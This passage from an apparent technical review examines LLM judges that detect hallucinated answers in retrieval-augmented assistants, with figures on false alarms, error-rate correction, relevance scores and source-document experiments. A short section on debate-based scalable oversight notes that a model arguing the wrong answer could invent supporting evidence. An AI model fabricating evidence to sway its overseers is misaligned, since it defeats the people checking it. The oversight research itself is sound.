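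Their analysis includes a task much like the judge's, in which a classifier receives an even mix of valid and false statements and must identify the valid ones. For facts that follow no learnable pattern, its error rate can approach one half, the same as guessing. But language models rarely make mistakes on facts that appear often in their training data, such as Einstein's birthday, and Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why training should produce errors in arithmetic. A judge could therefore check that three nights at 180 euros cost 540 euros, but it could not check that the limit is 180 euros without the source document.

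A judge can rule out some hotel limits without the source document, such as 2,000 euros. But an assistant that invents a limit will probably choose an ordinary one, because it learned from much the same public text as the judge. If a company has an unusually low limit of 95 euros, the correct answer may look more suspicious than the invented one, in which case the judge would do worse than chance.

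### Few errors, many false alarms

A judge that performs better than chance may still be of little use when errors are rare. Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers and 400 of them (4 percent) are wrong. The figures below are illustrative, but the two false alarm rates match those Kumar and colleagues measured for a judge without and with the source.

| | Weaker judge | Stronger judge |
|---|---|---|
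| Recall | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| False alarm rate | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Errors caught | 240 | 288 |
| Errors missed | 160 | 112 |
| False alarms | 4,128 | 1,440 |
| Precision | 5.5% | 16.7% |

With the weaker judge, reviewers would open 4,368 answers to find 240 errors, or about 18 answers per error. They would expect to find 175 errors in the same number of answers picked at random. The judge would save them little work, and 160 errors would remain among the answers it passed.

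The stronger judge catches only 48 more errors but triples the precision, mainly because it raises far fewer false alarms. A flag multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong, initially 4 to 96, by the recall divided by the false alarm rate. This factor is 1.4 for the weaker judge and 4.8 for the stronger one. For half of all flags to be right, it would have to be 24, which at a recall of 0.60 requires a false alarm rate of 2.5 percent.

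*From Tokens to Semantics*, written by researchers at the bank BNY, compares detectors at false alarm rates between 1 and 15 percent, because false alarms use up limited reviewing time. Kim and colleagues used their measured rates to calculate what share of each tool's flags would be correct if 2 percent of citations were fabricated. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest share of thirteen independent tools, at about 16 percent. It caught fewer than half of the fabrications but wrongly flagged only 5 percent of real citations. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91 percent of the fabrications, but fewer than one in 35 of its flags would be correct.

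### Estimating the error rate from the flags

A team may only want to know how often its assistant is wrong, for example to see whether an update made it worse. The share of flagged answers is a poor guide. The weaker judge flags 43.7 percent of answers when 4 percent are wrong. But if the team knows the judge's recall and false alarm rate, it can correct for them. Flags come from bad answers that the judge catches and good answers that it wrongly flags:

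flag rate = error rate × recall + (1 − error rate) × false alarm rate

Solving for the error rate gives:

error rate = (flag rate − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this correction to Rogan and Gladen (1978). *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction assumes a judge that is better than chance. If recall equals the false alarm rate, the denominator is zero and the flag rate does not depend on the error rate.

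For the weaker judge, the calculation is (0.4368 − 0.43) / (0.60 − 0.43) = 0.0068 / 0.17 = 0.04, which is correct. But dividing by 0.17 magnifies any mistake in the flag rate almost sixfold. A flag rate one percentage point too high gives an estimated error rate of 9.9 percent instead of 4, and one a point too low gives −1.9 percent, which is impossible. Chance alone can easily move the flag rate by nearly a point in a sample of 10,000 answers. For the stronger judge, the denominator is 0.57, so a one-point mistake moves the estimate by less than two points.

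The denominator is called Youden's J. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, explains that the variance of the corrected estimate grows with 1/J² and recommends reporting J before relying on such an estimate.

### Why the correction needs human labels

A judge's flags alone are not enough to calculate its recall and false alarm rate. A flag rate of 43.68 percent could come from the weaker judge when 4 percent of answers contain errors, from a perfect judge when 43.68 percent do, or from a judge that wrongly flags 43.68 percent of answers when none do. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) shows that in general neither unlimited data nor additional judges can determine which explanation is right.

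They find that pass-or-fail verdicts can be used to rank several assistants correctly if the judge is better than chance and has the same error rates on all of them. With three or more rating levels, even the ranking can remain uncertain.

People therefore have to label some answers as good or bad, and they need the policy to check company facts. The team compares their labels with the judge's verdicts. The sample needs enough bad answers to measure recall and enough good ones to measure the false alarm rate. At a 4 percent error rate, reviewers would have to label about 2,500 random answers to find 100 bad ones. Planting errors is quicker, but the result depends on which errors the team plants. The judges in Zhou and Lin's experiment would have had a recall of 0.99 on self-contradictions and 0.57 on altered numbers.

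Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the uncertainty that remains after the correction. When errors are rare, the false alarm rate usually contributes most of what the labels add. Its share of the variance is:

(1 − e)² × a × (1 − a) / (m × J²)

Here e is the error rate, a is the false alarm rate and m is the number of good answers that people have labelled. To estimate the error rate to within two percentage points with 95 percent confidence, the team would need about 75,000 labelled good answers for the weaker judge and 3,500 for the stronger one, even if it knew the flag rate and recall exactly. If people instead labelled a random sample and counted the errors, about 370 answers would be enough.

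A judge has to be quite accurate before the correction improves on this direct count. Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested several judges on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark of chatbot answers, and none was yet accurate enough for the correction to be clearly better. A team could reuse the same labels to correct many months of flags, but only if the judge's error rates stay the same.

Those rates may change when the company replaces the model behind its assistant. In Fiedler's test on biology exam questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on answers from one model and 0.09 on answers from another, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Using one model's rates to correct the results for both could make the better model look worse, with a confidence interval that excluded the right answer.

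Another method, prediction-powered inference, starts from the error rate that people found in the labelled sample and uses the judge only to adjust it. The team adds a fraction of the difference between the judge's flag rate on all answers and its flag rate on that sample. If the judge is poor, the fraction is small and the estimate stays close to the human one. Fiedler found that this method held up better than the Rogan–Gladen correction as J fell. But Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that it can be biased if errors are more or less common in the labelled sample than in live use, as they would be if the team had deliberately collected bad answers.

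## Relevance scores compared with human labels

A relevance score can closely match human judgments of which answers are relevant and still be little help in finding wrong answers. Most published comparisons use human labels for relevance, and only a few use labels that take correctness into account.

### Agreement about relevance

Es and colleagues tested the generated-question method when they introduced it in 2023. They chose 50 Wikipedia pages about events too recent to be in their model's training data and had ChatGPT write and answer a question about each page's introduction. To get a less relevant answer to the same question, they told ChatGPT to answer "in an incomplete manner". Two people then picked the more relevant answer in each pair. They agreed on about 90 percent of the pairs and settled the rest by discussion.

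The Ragas score matched people's choice between two answers in 78 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Two simpler methods did no better than guessing. ChatGPT's ratings from 0 to 10 matched people's choices in 52 percent of pairs, and its direct choices between the two answers matched in 40 percent. With only 50 pairs, the margin of error on the 78 percent is about 11 points. Es and colleagues attribute the mismatches largely to subtle differences between the answers.

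These pairs test whether the score drops when an answer leaves something out. A company monitor must compare scores across different questions, which is harder.

In *GroUSE*, Muller, Loison and colleagues (2024) tested individual scores on 144 cases they prepared, mostly from Wikipedia excerpts. Each case had a question, source passages and an answer designed to succeed or fail in a particular way. Three people estimated what proportion of each answer's facts was relevant. A relevance score from Ragas or DeepEval, using GPT-4 as the judge, passed a test if it came within 0.2 of the human average. Both tools failed many of the tests.

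One answer explained why the dome of the Pantheon is so solid. The annotators considered all of it relevant and scored it 1.0, but Ragas scored it 0.723. Another answer, about the orbits of Pluto and Neptune, digressed into a theory about Pluto's origin. The annotators scored it 0.802, and Ragas scored it 0.673. Ragas ranked the two answers in the same order as the annotators, but a threshold of 0.75 would have flagged both.

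The 0.2 rule puts Ragas at a disadvantage because the Ragas score doesn't estimate a proportion of facts. The Pantheon result is therefore better evidence against reading the score as a percentage than against using it to rank answers.

*GroUSE* also compared two ways of validating a judge. Several models rated the relevance of answers from 1 to 5, with a reference answer for comparison. Muller and colleagues measured how closely each model's ratings followed GPT-4's on 200 answers, and how many of the 144 tests the model passed. Prometheus 2 8x7B, a model trained to judge answers, had a correlation of 0.64 with GPT-4 and passed 62 percent of the relevance tests. Mixtral 8x7B, the general-purpose model it was built from, had a lower correlation of 0.59 but passed 81 percent.

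A judge that puts answers in roughly the right order can correlate well with reference ratings and still miss the clear failures that a hallucination test is meant to catch. The correlations here were with GPT-4's ratings, not people's, but a judge that ranks answers much as people do could also miss those failures.

### The same answers, different scores

Roychowdhury, Soman and colleagues at the equipment maker Ericsson used material closer to a company's in *Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain* (2024). They put 715 questions about mobile-network standards to an assistant that received one retrieved passage per question, then compared its scores when the search found the right passage and when it found a wrong one.

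The table gives the reported averages for four embedding models, all used with Mistral 7B as the language model. "Adapted" models had further training on telecom text. For factual correctness, a judge compares the answer with a reference answer.

| Embedding model | Relevance, right passage | Relevance, wrong passage | Factual correctness, right passage | Factual correctness, wrong passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
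| BGE | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.24 |
| BGE, adapted | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| LLM-Embedder | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| LLM-Embedder, adapted | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.24 |

When the search failed, factual correctness fell by about two thirds, while relevance fell by 0.05 at most. Switching the embedding model changed relevance far more. A relevance threshold of 0.75 would pass the average answer based on a wrong passage when LLM-Embedder is used, but flag the average answer based on a right passage when the adapted BGE model is used.

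If the scores in the first row follow a bell curve, we can estimate from their spread that relevance separates the two groups with an AUROC of about 0.61. That is a little better than chance, perhaps because a wrong passage sometimes leads to an off-topic answer. But this measures how well the score detects failed searches rather than wrong answers, since some answers from wrong passages were still correct.

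Roychowdhury and colleagues also found that some of the generated questions were wrong or merely paraphrased the answer. They object mainly to the cosine similarity, because some embedding models give high values even to random pairs of sentences. Malin and colleagues similarly point out that sentences on the same subject can have very similar embeddings even if they state different facts. Roychowdhury and colleagues concluded that the relevance score was too unreliable to interpret, and left it out when they compared scores with experts' verdicts on correctness.

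The choice of software matters for other scores too. In *A Meta-Analysis of Evaluation Framework Reliability and Cross-Domain Generalization*, Neloy and Islam (2026) applied twenty evaluation frameworks to the same 200 examples and attributed nearly all the variation in the results to differences between the frameworks.

### When people rate almost everything relevant

*ragR* reports much higher agreement with people, but we can learn little from it. The researchers asked an assistant 30 questions about each of three texts: an anatomy textbook, a UNESCO policy brief on social media, and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Every question had an answer in the text. Two people rated each answer's relevance as 0, 0.5 or 1. The software scored each answer with the generated-question method, using GPT-4o mini as the judge, and the researchers converted the scores to the same three levels with cut-offs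 at 0.25 and 0.75.

Both people gave every answer about anatomy or the policy brief a 1. A program that gave every answer a 1 would therefore have matched them perfectly on those two texts and beaten the relevance score on all three. The last column is a form of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for near misses.

| Text | Score matches people | "Always 1" matches people | Weighted kappa, score and people |
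|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy textbook | 90% | 100% | 0 |
| Policy brief | 80% | 100% | 0 |
| *Alice* | 82% | 95% | −0.07 |

Kappa is 0 in the first two rows because of how it is calculated. On anatomy, 27 of the 30 answers scored 1. People labelled all 30 as 1, so the scores and labels would agree on 27 answers whichever three scored lower. Expected chance agreement and observed agreement are therefore both 0.9, and kappa is (0.9 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9) = 0. Since people labelled none of these answers irrelevant, the comparison can't show whether the score is good at spotting irrelevant answers.

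*ragR* nevertheless describes the agreement as strong, partly because another measure, Gwet's AC2, was between 0.85 and 0.95. AC2's estimate of chance agreement is low when one rating dominates, so AC2 stays close to the raw percentage of matches. The "always 1" program would have had a perfect AC2 of 1 on the first two texts.

Only the answers that people marked down can show whether the relevance score detects irrelevance. The published error figures imply that there were two, both about *Alice*. Both people gave one of them a 0, and one person gave the other a 0.5. Both answers received the top relevance score, while 13 answers that both people considered fully relevant received lower scores. Two answers are far too few to estimate recall, but these results provide little evidence that the score can find irrelevant answers.

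### Relevance as a detector of wrong answers

*Benchmarking Hallucination Detection Methods in RAG* (Goh, Auner and colleagues, 2024) directly tested whether a low Ragas relevance score indicates a wrong answer. The study used four public datasets with answers already labeled for correctness and counted every incorrect answer as a hallucination. Every detector used GPT-4o mini. Ragas's faithfulness score, unlike its relevance score, checked the answer against the source passages.

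Goh and colleagues measured AUROC on each dataset and found relevance scores "mostly ineffective". They argue that wrong answers from modern models are usually relevant to the question and "just fail to accurately answer it". The Trustworthy Language Model (TLM) was the best detector on all four datasets. It combines a model's rating of the answer with its confidence and the consistency of repeated answers.

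| Dataset | Material | Other detectors that did relatively well |
|---|---|---|
| FinanceBench | Companies' financial statements | Direct rating by the model |
| PubMedQA | Medical abstracts | Faithfulness, DeepEval's hallucination score and direct rating, all moderately |
| DROP | Wikipedia passages that require reasoning | The team's improved version of Ragas and direct rating |
| CovidQA | Scientific articles about COVID-19 | Faithfulness |

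The researchers work for Cleanlab, which sells TLM, so TLM's first place needs independent confirmation. The poor result for relevance is easier to believe because it follows from how the score works. This is clearest in FinanceBench, where the answers are often bare figures such as "$2850.00". A model given only that figure cannot reconstruct a question about Kraft Heinz's working capital, whether or not the figure is correct.

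The short answers also caused problems for faithfulness scoring. The original Ragas software returned an error instead of a score for 83.5 percent of FinanceBench examples and 58.9 percent of DROP examples. The team's improved version, which used a newer model and added a full stop to answers that lacked one, removed almost all the errors but hardly improved hallucination detection on FinanceBench.

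A later benchmark, *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (2025), lists five detection methods, including TLM, but no relevance score.

Further evidence comes from correlations between relevance scores and people's ratings of overall quality. In the 2024 paper *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Oro, Granata and colleagues had three experts compare an assistant's answers with reference answers and rate them from 1 (totally incorrect or irrelevant) to 5 (completely correct and relevant). The assistant answered 50 questions on each of three kinds of material, including a set of Italian asset-management documents.

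The researchers tested two relevance scores. For the Ragas score, the model that generated the questions was given the answer and the retrieved passages. For the score from TruLens, another evaluation tool, a judge was given the question, the passages and the answer, and rated relevance directly. The table gives Spearman correlations, which measure how similarly two methods rank the answers (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). In each cell, the first figure is for GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge and the second is for GPT-4 Turbo.

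| Material | Ragas relevance | TruLens relevance | Ragas correctness, with a reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 0.23, 0.15 | 0.44, 0.42 | 0.72, 0.67 |
| Film scripts | 0.48, 0.41 | 0.57, 0.21 | 0.79, 0.78 |
| Asset-management documents | 0.15, 0.23 | 0.18, 0.28 | 0.05, 0.53 |

With 50 answers, chance alone can easily produce correlations of up to about 0.28, and both Ragas relevance correlations for the asset-management documents are below that. A reference answer helped a lot on books and films, but on the company's material it helped only the stronger judge.

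Even the higher correlations for film scripts do not show that relevance detects false answers, because the experts' scale combines relevance with correctness. The scale in *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026) clearly illustrates this problem. Two employees of the telecoms company Orange rated 96 answers about its business documents, giving 1 to off-topic answers and 2 to false ones. The off-topic hotel answer, D, would therefore rank below the false one, B. A relevance score could correlate with these ratings by picking out off-topic answers like D, without detecting false ones like B.

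Brabant also warns that when all the answers come from one assistant, a correlation may reflect the questions more than the answers. A score that measured only how easy each question was would correlate with people's ratings, because easy questions tend to get better answers, but it would be the same for every assistant. Brabant recommends testing at least two assistants on the same questions, so that researchers can compare different answers to one question. Oro and colleagues tested only one assistant, but their low correlations are still informative, because a score that barely correlates with people's ratings can't be measuring what those people rated.

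### What relevance catches in the hotel answers

Among the hotel answers, the relevance score should be low for D, which is about meals, but high for B and E, even though they give wrong limits. *GroUSE* makes the same distinction in its tests, where an answer that distorts its source should get the top mark for relevance and fail on faithfulness.

F, the refusal, is likely to score low even when it is accurate. *ragR* left unanswerable questions out of its test for this reason. Partial refusals also score lower. *Navigating Global AI Regulation* (2026) describes an assistant that answers questions about AI law. Its Ragas relevance score averaged 0.92 on questions about a single entity and 0.75 on comparisons between jurisdictions. When the search found documents for only one jurisdiction, the assistant correctly reported the gap, which kept its faithfulness score high but lowered its relevance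 score.

Suppose 100 answers include 70 like A, which are correct, 15 like B or E, 5 like D and 10 accurate refusals like F. A relevance score that worked perfectly would flag the five off-topic answers and, under a rule that penalises refusals, the ten refusals as well. None of these 15 answers is false or unsupported, so as a hallucination detector the score would have a recall of 0 and a false alarm rate of 15 in 85, or 0.18. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.41, worse than flagging answers at random. If the company also counted off-topic answers as bad, balanced accuracy would rise to 0.56, but all 15 answers like B or E would still pass.

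*GroUSE* leaves relevance undefined when the assistant declines to answer, so it does not penalise refusals. A separate check, which needs the source document, then establishes whether the source passages lacked the information.

A relevance score is still useful for finding answers that miss the question or cover only part of it. Low scores can also help a team find gaps in its document collection, as they could for the AI-law assistant when its search missed a jurisdiction. A team can also compare old and new versions of its assistant on the same questions if it keeps the same judge and embedding model.

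## Experiments that hide or show the source document

Relevance scores miss false answers like B, but a judge that has the travel policy should catch more of them. Several research teams have measured how much the source document helps by having the same judges assess the same answers without it and then with it.

### One answer, judged twice

RAGTruth, a public collection of RAG answers in which people marked the errors, includes a question about the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that the cost could not be determined from them. The annotators marked this reply as contradicting its source. Kumar and colleagues gave a judge the reply alone in three runs, and it found nothing wrong in any of them. When the judge also had the passages, it flagged the reply and cited the first passage, which gives a range of 100 to 300 dollars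 per square foot. Answer F has the same fault if the search found the hotel limit.

The study, published in October 2026, makes this comparison on seven public datasets. It adds or removes the source while keeping the model, its instructions and the scoring the same. The main judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, assessed each item three times. When it wrote out its complaints, the researchers counted those from all three runs, which raises both recall and false alarms. Two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, judged some of the same material.

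The judge without the source did not see the same things on every dataset:

| Dataset | Material | What the judge without the source saw | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-AggreFact | Claims to check | The claim | The document |
| RAGTruth | RAG answers and summaries | The answer; in a separate test, also the question | The retrieved passages |
| FRANK | News summaries | The summary | The article |
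| HaluEval | Answers, dialogue replies, summaries | The text, plus any question or earlier dialogue | The supporting text |
| WMT-MQM | Translations | The translation | The original sentence |
| IFEval | Responses to detailed instructions | The response and a list of possible requirements | The instruction |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic (feedback test only) | The worked solution | The problem |

The judge also received a list of error types to look for, so it had more help than a judge asked only for a truthfulness score.

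### What the source changed

Kumar and colleagues tested three judges on 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, 100 from each of its eleven collections. The judges had to decide whether a document supported each claim, and human labels gave the correct answers. Without the document, the judges had balanced accuracies of 0.565 to 0.587, not far above chance. With it, they reached 0.775 to 0.795. The false alarm rate fell from 43 to 15 percent, and the document helped in all eleven collections.

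RAGTruth is a harder test because the judge must quote the faulty words. The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low. The sample had 250 answers with errors and 50 without.

| Judge | F1 without the source | F1 with the source |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.193 | 0.336 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.185 | 0.379 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.217 | 0.476 |

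Opus without the passages did worse than Gemini with them, although Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much. Replacing Gemini with Opus raised F1 by only 0.024 without the passages, but by 0.140 with them. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that three judges are too few to prove that no model could do well without the source. Still, a company with a limited budget should supply the passages before paying for a better judge.

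Many company judges receive the employee's question as well as the answer. In the separate test on RAGTruth, adding the question changed each judge's F1 by less than 0.02.

On news summaries, the judge caught more errors without the article but was less accurate overall, so a team that counted only the errors caught would have chosen the wrong set-up. Without the article, the judge flagged 93 percent of the sentences with errors but also 80 percent of the correct ones, which gave it a balanced accuracy of 0.565. With the article, it flagged 84 percent of the sentences with errors and only 31 percent of the correct ones, and its balanced accuracy rose to 0.769.

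Kumar and colleagues also tried to improve the judge that doesn't see the source by adding a program that looks for contradictions within the answer. On RAGTruth, this cut false alarms from 12.4 to 4.3 per error-free answer, but recall fell from 0.65 to 0.30. The answers are mostly consistent internally, even where the marked errors contradict the source passages.

The source should help most with errors that can't be seen in the answer. To test this, the researchers sorted 49 types of error by the location of the evidence before they scored the results. On average, the source lowered recall by 0.10 for errors visible in the text and raised it by 0.21 for errors whose evidence lies entirely outside it. The rank correlation was 0.65, or 0.58 without translations from English into German and Russian. On those translations, giving the judge the original sentence lowered recall by 7 to 11 points,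 perhaps because it drew attention away from the quality of the translation.

### How far to trust these figures

Some of the results depend on how the researchers matched the problems a judge reported to the errors people had marked. In a larger RAGTruth sample with 562 marked errors, they used a small language model to check whether each reported problem described a marked error. By this method, the judge found 65 percent of the errors without the source and 91 percent with it. A second method counted an error as found whenever the judge quoted the faulty words, which raised the figures to 95 percent without the source and 92 percent with it.

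The second method favors a judge that quotes nearly everything, because the judge doesn't have to say what is wrong. The first relies on another model's decisions, which no person checked. A model from a different company repeated a sample of these decisions and agreed with 92 percent of them for the judge without the source and 96 percent for the judge with it. That is reassuring, but the LLM-AggreFact results and the F1 scores in the table are stronger evidence because they don't depend on such matching. The news results do, although an earlier run scored by quotation showed a similar gain, from 0.59 to 0.79.

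The researchers wrote down 83 predictions with numerical targets and tested 81. Only 32 met their targets, though 50 went in the predicted direction. Most of the failed predictions were estimates of an effect's size based on theory, while most of the simple comparisons between judges with and without the source came out as expected. The researchers stored the predictions in a private repository with no outside timestamp, so readers cannot confirm when the predictions were written. They had also seen some of the results before making their first prediction.

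All three authors work at Hosho, which has a commercial interest in evaluation. The software directory devops-actions (2026) lists a Hosho tool that rates the prompts given to AI agents. The main comparison does not promote that tool, and the paper reports each of its failed predictions, but replication by others matters more than either of these facts.

### Medical answers and public claims

Two university-led studies with different material also found that judges do better when given the source. In the more recent one, *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had eleven language models answer questions about misleading information on Japanese social media, then split the answers into claims. Three professional annotators labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence, using web pages from an approved list of sites. Six judges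 then classified 1,738 claims with different amounts of evidence. The table gives the average F1 over the three labels; random guessing would score about 0.31.

| What the judge saw | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Four smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 0.549 | 0.600 | 0.444–0.490 |
| The claim and the deciding passage | 0.770 | 0.753 | 0.691–0.752 |
| The claim and the page containing it | 0.701 | 0.718 | 0.569–0.670 |
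| The claim and extracts from up to ten pages | 0.700 | 0.705 | 0.458–0.624 |

All four smaller models did better with the deciding passage than either commercial model did without it. Part of this gain arises because about a third of the claims were labelled "not enough evidence", a label that depends on what the approved pages contain. A model that called such a claim supported because it is true would be marked wrong. The test therefore measures whether the approved pages support a claim rather than whether the claim is true, which suits a company whose assistant must keep to company documents.

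Even with the full page, judges were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones. In a reply to the hotel question, for example, the limit is the direct answer, and a sentence about keeping receipts is supplementary. Sonnet 5 was right on 67 percent of direct answers and 77 percent of supplementary claims. GPT-5.1 was right on 71 and 75 percent, a smaller difference that could be due to chance.

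*MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges could tell true answers to questions based on medical research papers from false answers written by a model, with and without the relevant source text. For nine general-purpose models, average F1 rose from 0.533 without the source to 0.784 with it.

That gain probably overstates the usual benefit. The researchers preferred false answers that had fooled at least one of three models working without the source, and those three models were also among the nine judges. GPT-4o, which was not one of the three, gained less, rising from 0.737 to 0.877. One medical model, OpenBioLLM, got worse with the source, falling from 0.484 to 0.424, although the paper's text says that every model benefited.

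Pandit and colleagues also let judges that couldn't see the source document reply "not sure". GPT-4o then gave a definite verdict on only 34 percent of the answers, and its F1 on those was 0.80, compared with 0.74 when it had to decide every time. Adding this option to a truthfulness scale would show a team which answers the judge can't assess, but those might include nearly all the answers about a private travel policy.

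### When the source helps less

In the study by Kumar and colleagues, showing the judge the source document barely helped on two parts of HaluEval. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.614 to 0.639 for dialogue and from 0.689 to 0.700 for summaries of long documents, and both gains could be due to chance. The researchers suspect that the judge could not make use of so much text.

Other evidence supports this explanation for long documents. In the Japanese study, most judges were less accurate when they had to find the deciding passage within a page. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) found that accuracy falls as the input gets longer and depends on where the evidence appears in the prompt.

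The long documents in HaluEval do contain usable evidence. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a smaller model trained to detect HaluEval's hallucinations. Its F1 on summaries was 0.96 with the source and about a quarter lower without it. The model was trained with the source present, so some of that drop may come from the unfamiliar input. Dialogue was the hardest part for this detector too, but the paper attributes this to short, implicit replies rather than length.

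A company that gives its judge an entire policy manual could therefore see much less benefit than one that gives it the right page.

### Which passages, and how many

The judge needs the right source, and extra text alone is not enough. When Kumar and colleagues gave it passages from a different RAGTruth question, recall rose from 0.61 to 0.76, but false alarms also rose, from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. The judge was flagging more of everything, and some of those flags happened to be on real errors. With the right passages, recall was 0.92 and false alarms fell to 7.5.

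Wrong passages also make the assistant's answers less accurate. Two models answered HaluEval questions with accuracies of 0.32 and 0.45 without supporting text, and 0.93 and 0.95 with all of it. With text from another question, both scored 0.20.

Irrelevant documents do less damage when the right source is also present. Adding two, five and ten of them lowered the judge's recall from 0.92 to 0.90, 0.89 and 0.87, respectively.

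A small part of the source may be enough for the judge to check an answer. On 166 RAGTruth answers, the researchers gave the judge only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, about 11 percent of the text. Recall was 0.908, compared with 0.927 for the full source, and false alarms rose slightly, from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. The false-alarm baseline is lower here because the judge also had explicit requirements to check. When the judge got everything except those sentences, false alarms nearly tripled. Numbering the source sentences and requiring the judge to cite one for each complaint gave the best results, cutting false alarms to 2.88 and leaving recall almost unchanged at 0.922.

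Asking the judge to restate the source before giving its verdict did not help. On HaluEval's long summaries, balanced accuracy fell from 0.700 to 0.665, even though most restatements were accurate.

Research on debate also shows how much a judge can do with extracts. In these experiments, two models that have read a text argue for different answers to a question, and a judge that has not read the text picks one. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used difficult questions about science-fiction stories, each with one right and one wrong answer. Language-model judges that saw only the question and the two answers were right 48 percent of the time, no better than guessing. Judges were right 92.5 percent of the time with the full story, and 76 percent of the time with a debate in which a program checked every quotation against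 the story.

The 48 percent result is probably the closest of these to the case of a company's private policy, because general knowledge can't reveal what happens in a story or what the policy says. A company's judge has a slightly different task, since it rates one answer instead of choosing between two. Khan and colleagues also warn that their method depends on quotations the judge can trust. Without them, a model arguing for the wrong answer could invent a version of the story that supports it.

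Human judges did better than models in the same experiment. They were right 60 percent of the time when they saw only the question and answers, and 88 percent of the time after a debate. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), where people also did the debating, human judges were right 84 percent of the time.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with four judge models and three sets of questions about texts. All four judges did best when they read the article themselves, and the weakest gained nothing from a debate. More recent debate research, such as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), pairs strong debaters with weaker judges instead of hiding a text, so it cannot measure how much seeing the source helps a judge.

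### When the question gets in the way

On HaluEval's question-answering part, removing the question from a judge that already lacked the source raised its balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.790. Kumar and colleagues had expected the judge to do worse. The share of correct answers it flagged fell from 54 percent with the question to 20 percent with the answer alone. That is not much higher than the 15 percent it flagged when it had the supporting text.

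Their explanation is that the question leads the judge to produce its own answer and then reject any answer that differs. A judge that produced a hotel limit of 150 euros, for instance, would reject the correct limit of 180. But the instructions also differed between the two tests, so the question may not be the only cause.

The 0.790 would probably not carry over to a company assistant, because HaluEval's false answers are unusually easy to recognise. According to *PARALLAX* (2026), a simple classifier that uses only the surface text separates HaluEval's correct and hallucinated answers with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.71 for *MedHallu*. The trained detector in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* had an F1 of 0.97 on HaluEval's questions with the source and 0.96 without it. High scores on this dataset are therefore poor evidence that a judge can detect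 hallucinations without the source.

More context made some judges too lenient. When Niwa and colleagues added the question and the full answer each claim came from, GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 changed little in most conditions, but all four smaller models got much worse. One of them, LLM-jp-4, called 54 percent of claims supported when it had the deciding passage. With the question and full answer added, it called 93 percent supported, apparently because it treated the answer as evidence.

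### A reference answer in place of the source

A company that has written reference answers for its test questions might give the judge those answers instead of the source document. Kumar and colleagues found that this can help or harm, depending on how many different answers are acceptable.

The reference was a good summary written by a person for news summaries, and the one correct answer for HaluEval questions. The table shows balanced accuracy with Gemini as the judge.

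| What the judge saw besides the output | News summaries | Single-answer questions |
|---|---|---|
| No source or reference | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Reference only | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Source only | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Source and reference | 0.618 | About 0.90 |

On news summaries, giving the judge a reference summary as well as the article raised the false alarm rate from 31 to 70 percent. Two good summaries of an article can select different facts, and the judge seems to have flagged correct sentences because the reference did not contain them, even though it could check them against the article.

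That mistake could not occur on the single-answer questions. Their correct answers also repeat the reference, which makes them easy to approve, so recall, the share of false answers the judge caught, is a fairer comparison. Recall was 88 percent when the judge had the reference and 85 percent when it had the source. Each result comes from one dataset and one judge, though three runs of each gave similar figures.

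By this reasoning, a reference answer of "180 euros" should help a judge check the hotel limit, but a reference answer to "How should I prepare for a business trip?" could lead the judge to flag good advice that the reference omits.

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna and Yan, 2025) tested fifteen models on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had already assessed. Reasoning before the verdict hardly helped and web search helped moderately, but giving the models PolitiFact's own summaries raised average F1 by 233 percent. Those summaries come from the organisation that assessed the claims, so they are closer to reference answers than to source documents such as a travel policy. The gain is therefore weaker evidence of how much ordinary source documents help.

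*HistoriQA-ThirdRepublic* (2026), a study of questions about French parliamentary history, gave the judge the original documents instead. The judge approved all 20 answers that people had marked correct, but with so few answers, its actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 14 percent.

Judges may also agree less with one another when they lack the grading rules. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three models graded Thai bar-exam essays. Withholding the grading regulation lowered their agreement from 0.77 to 0.57, where 1 is perfect. Agreement does not show whether the grades were right.

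### A small model with the source

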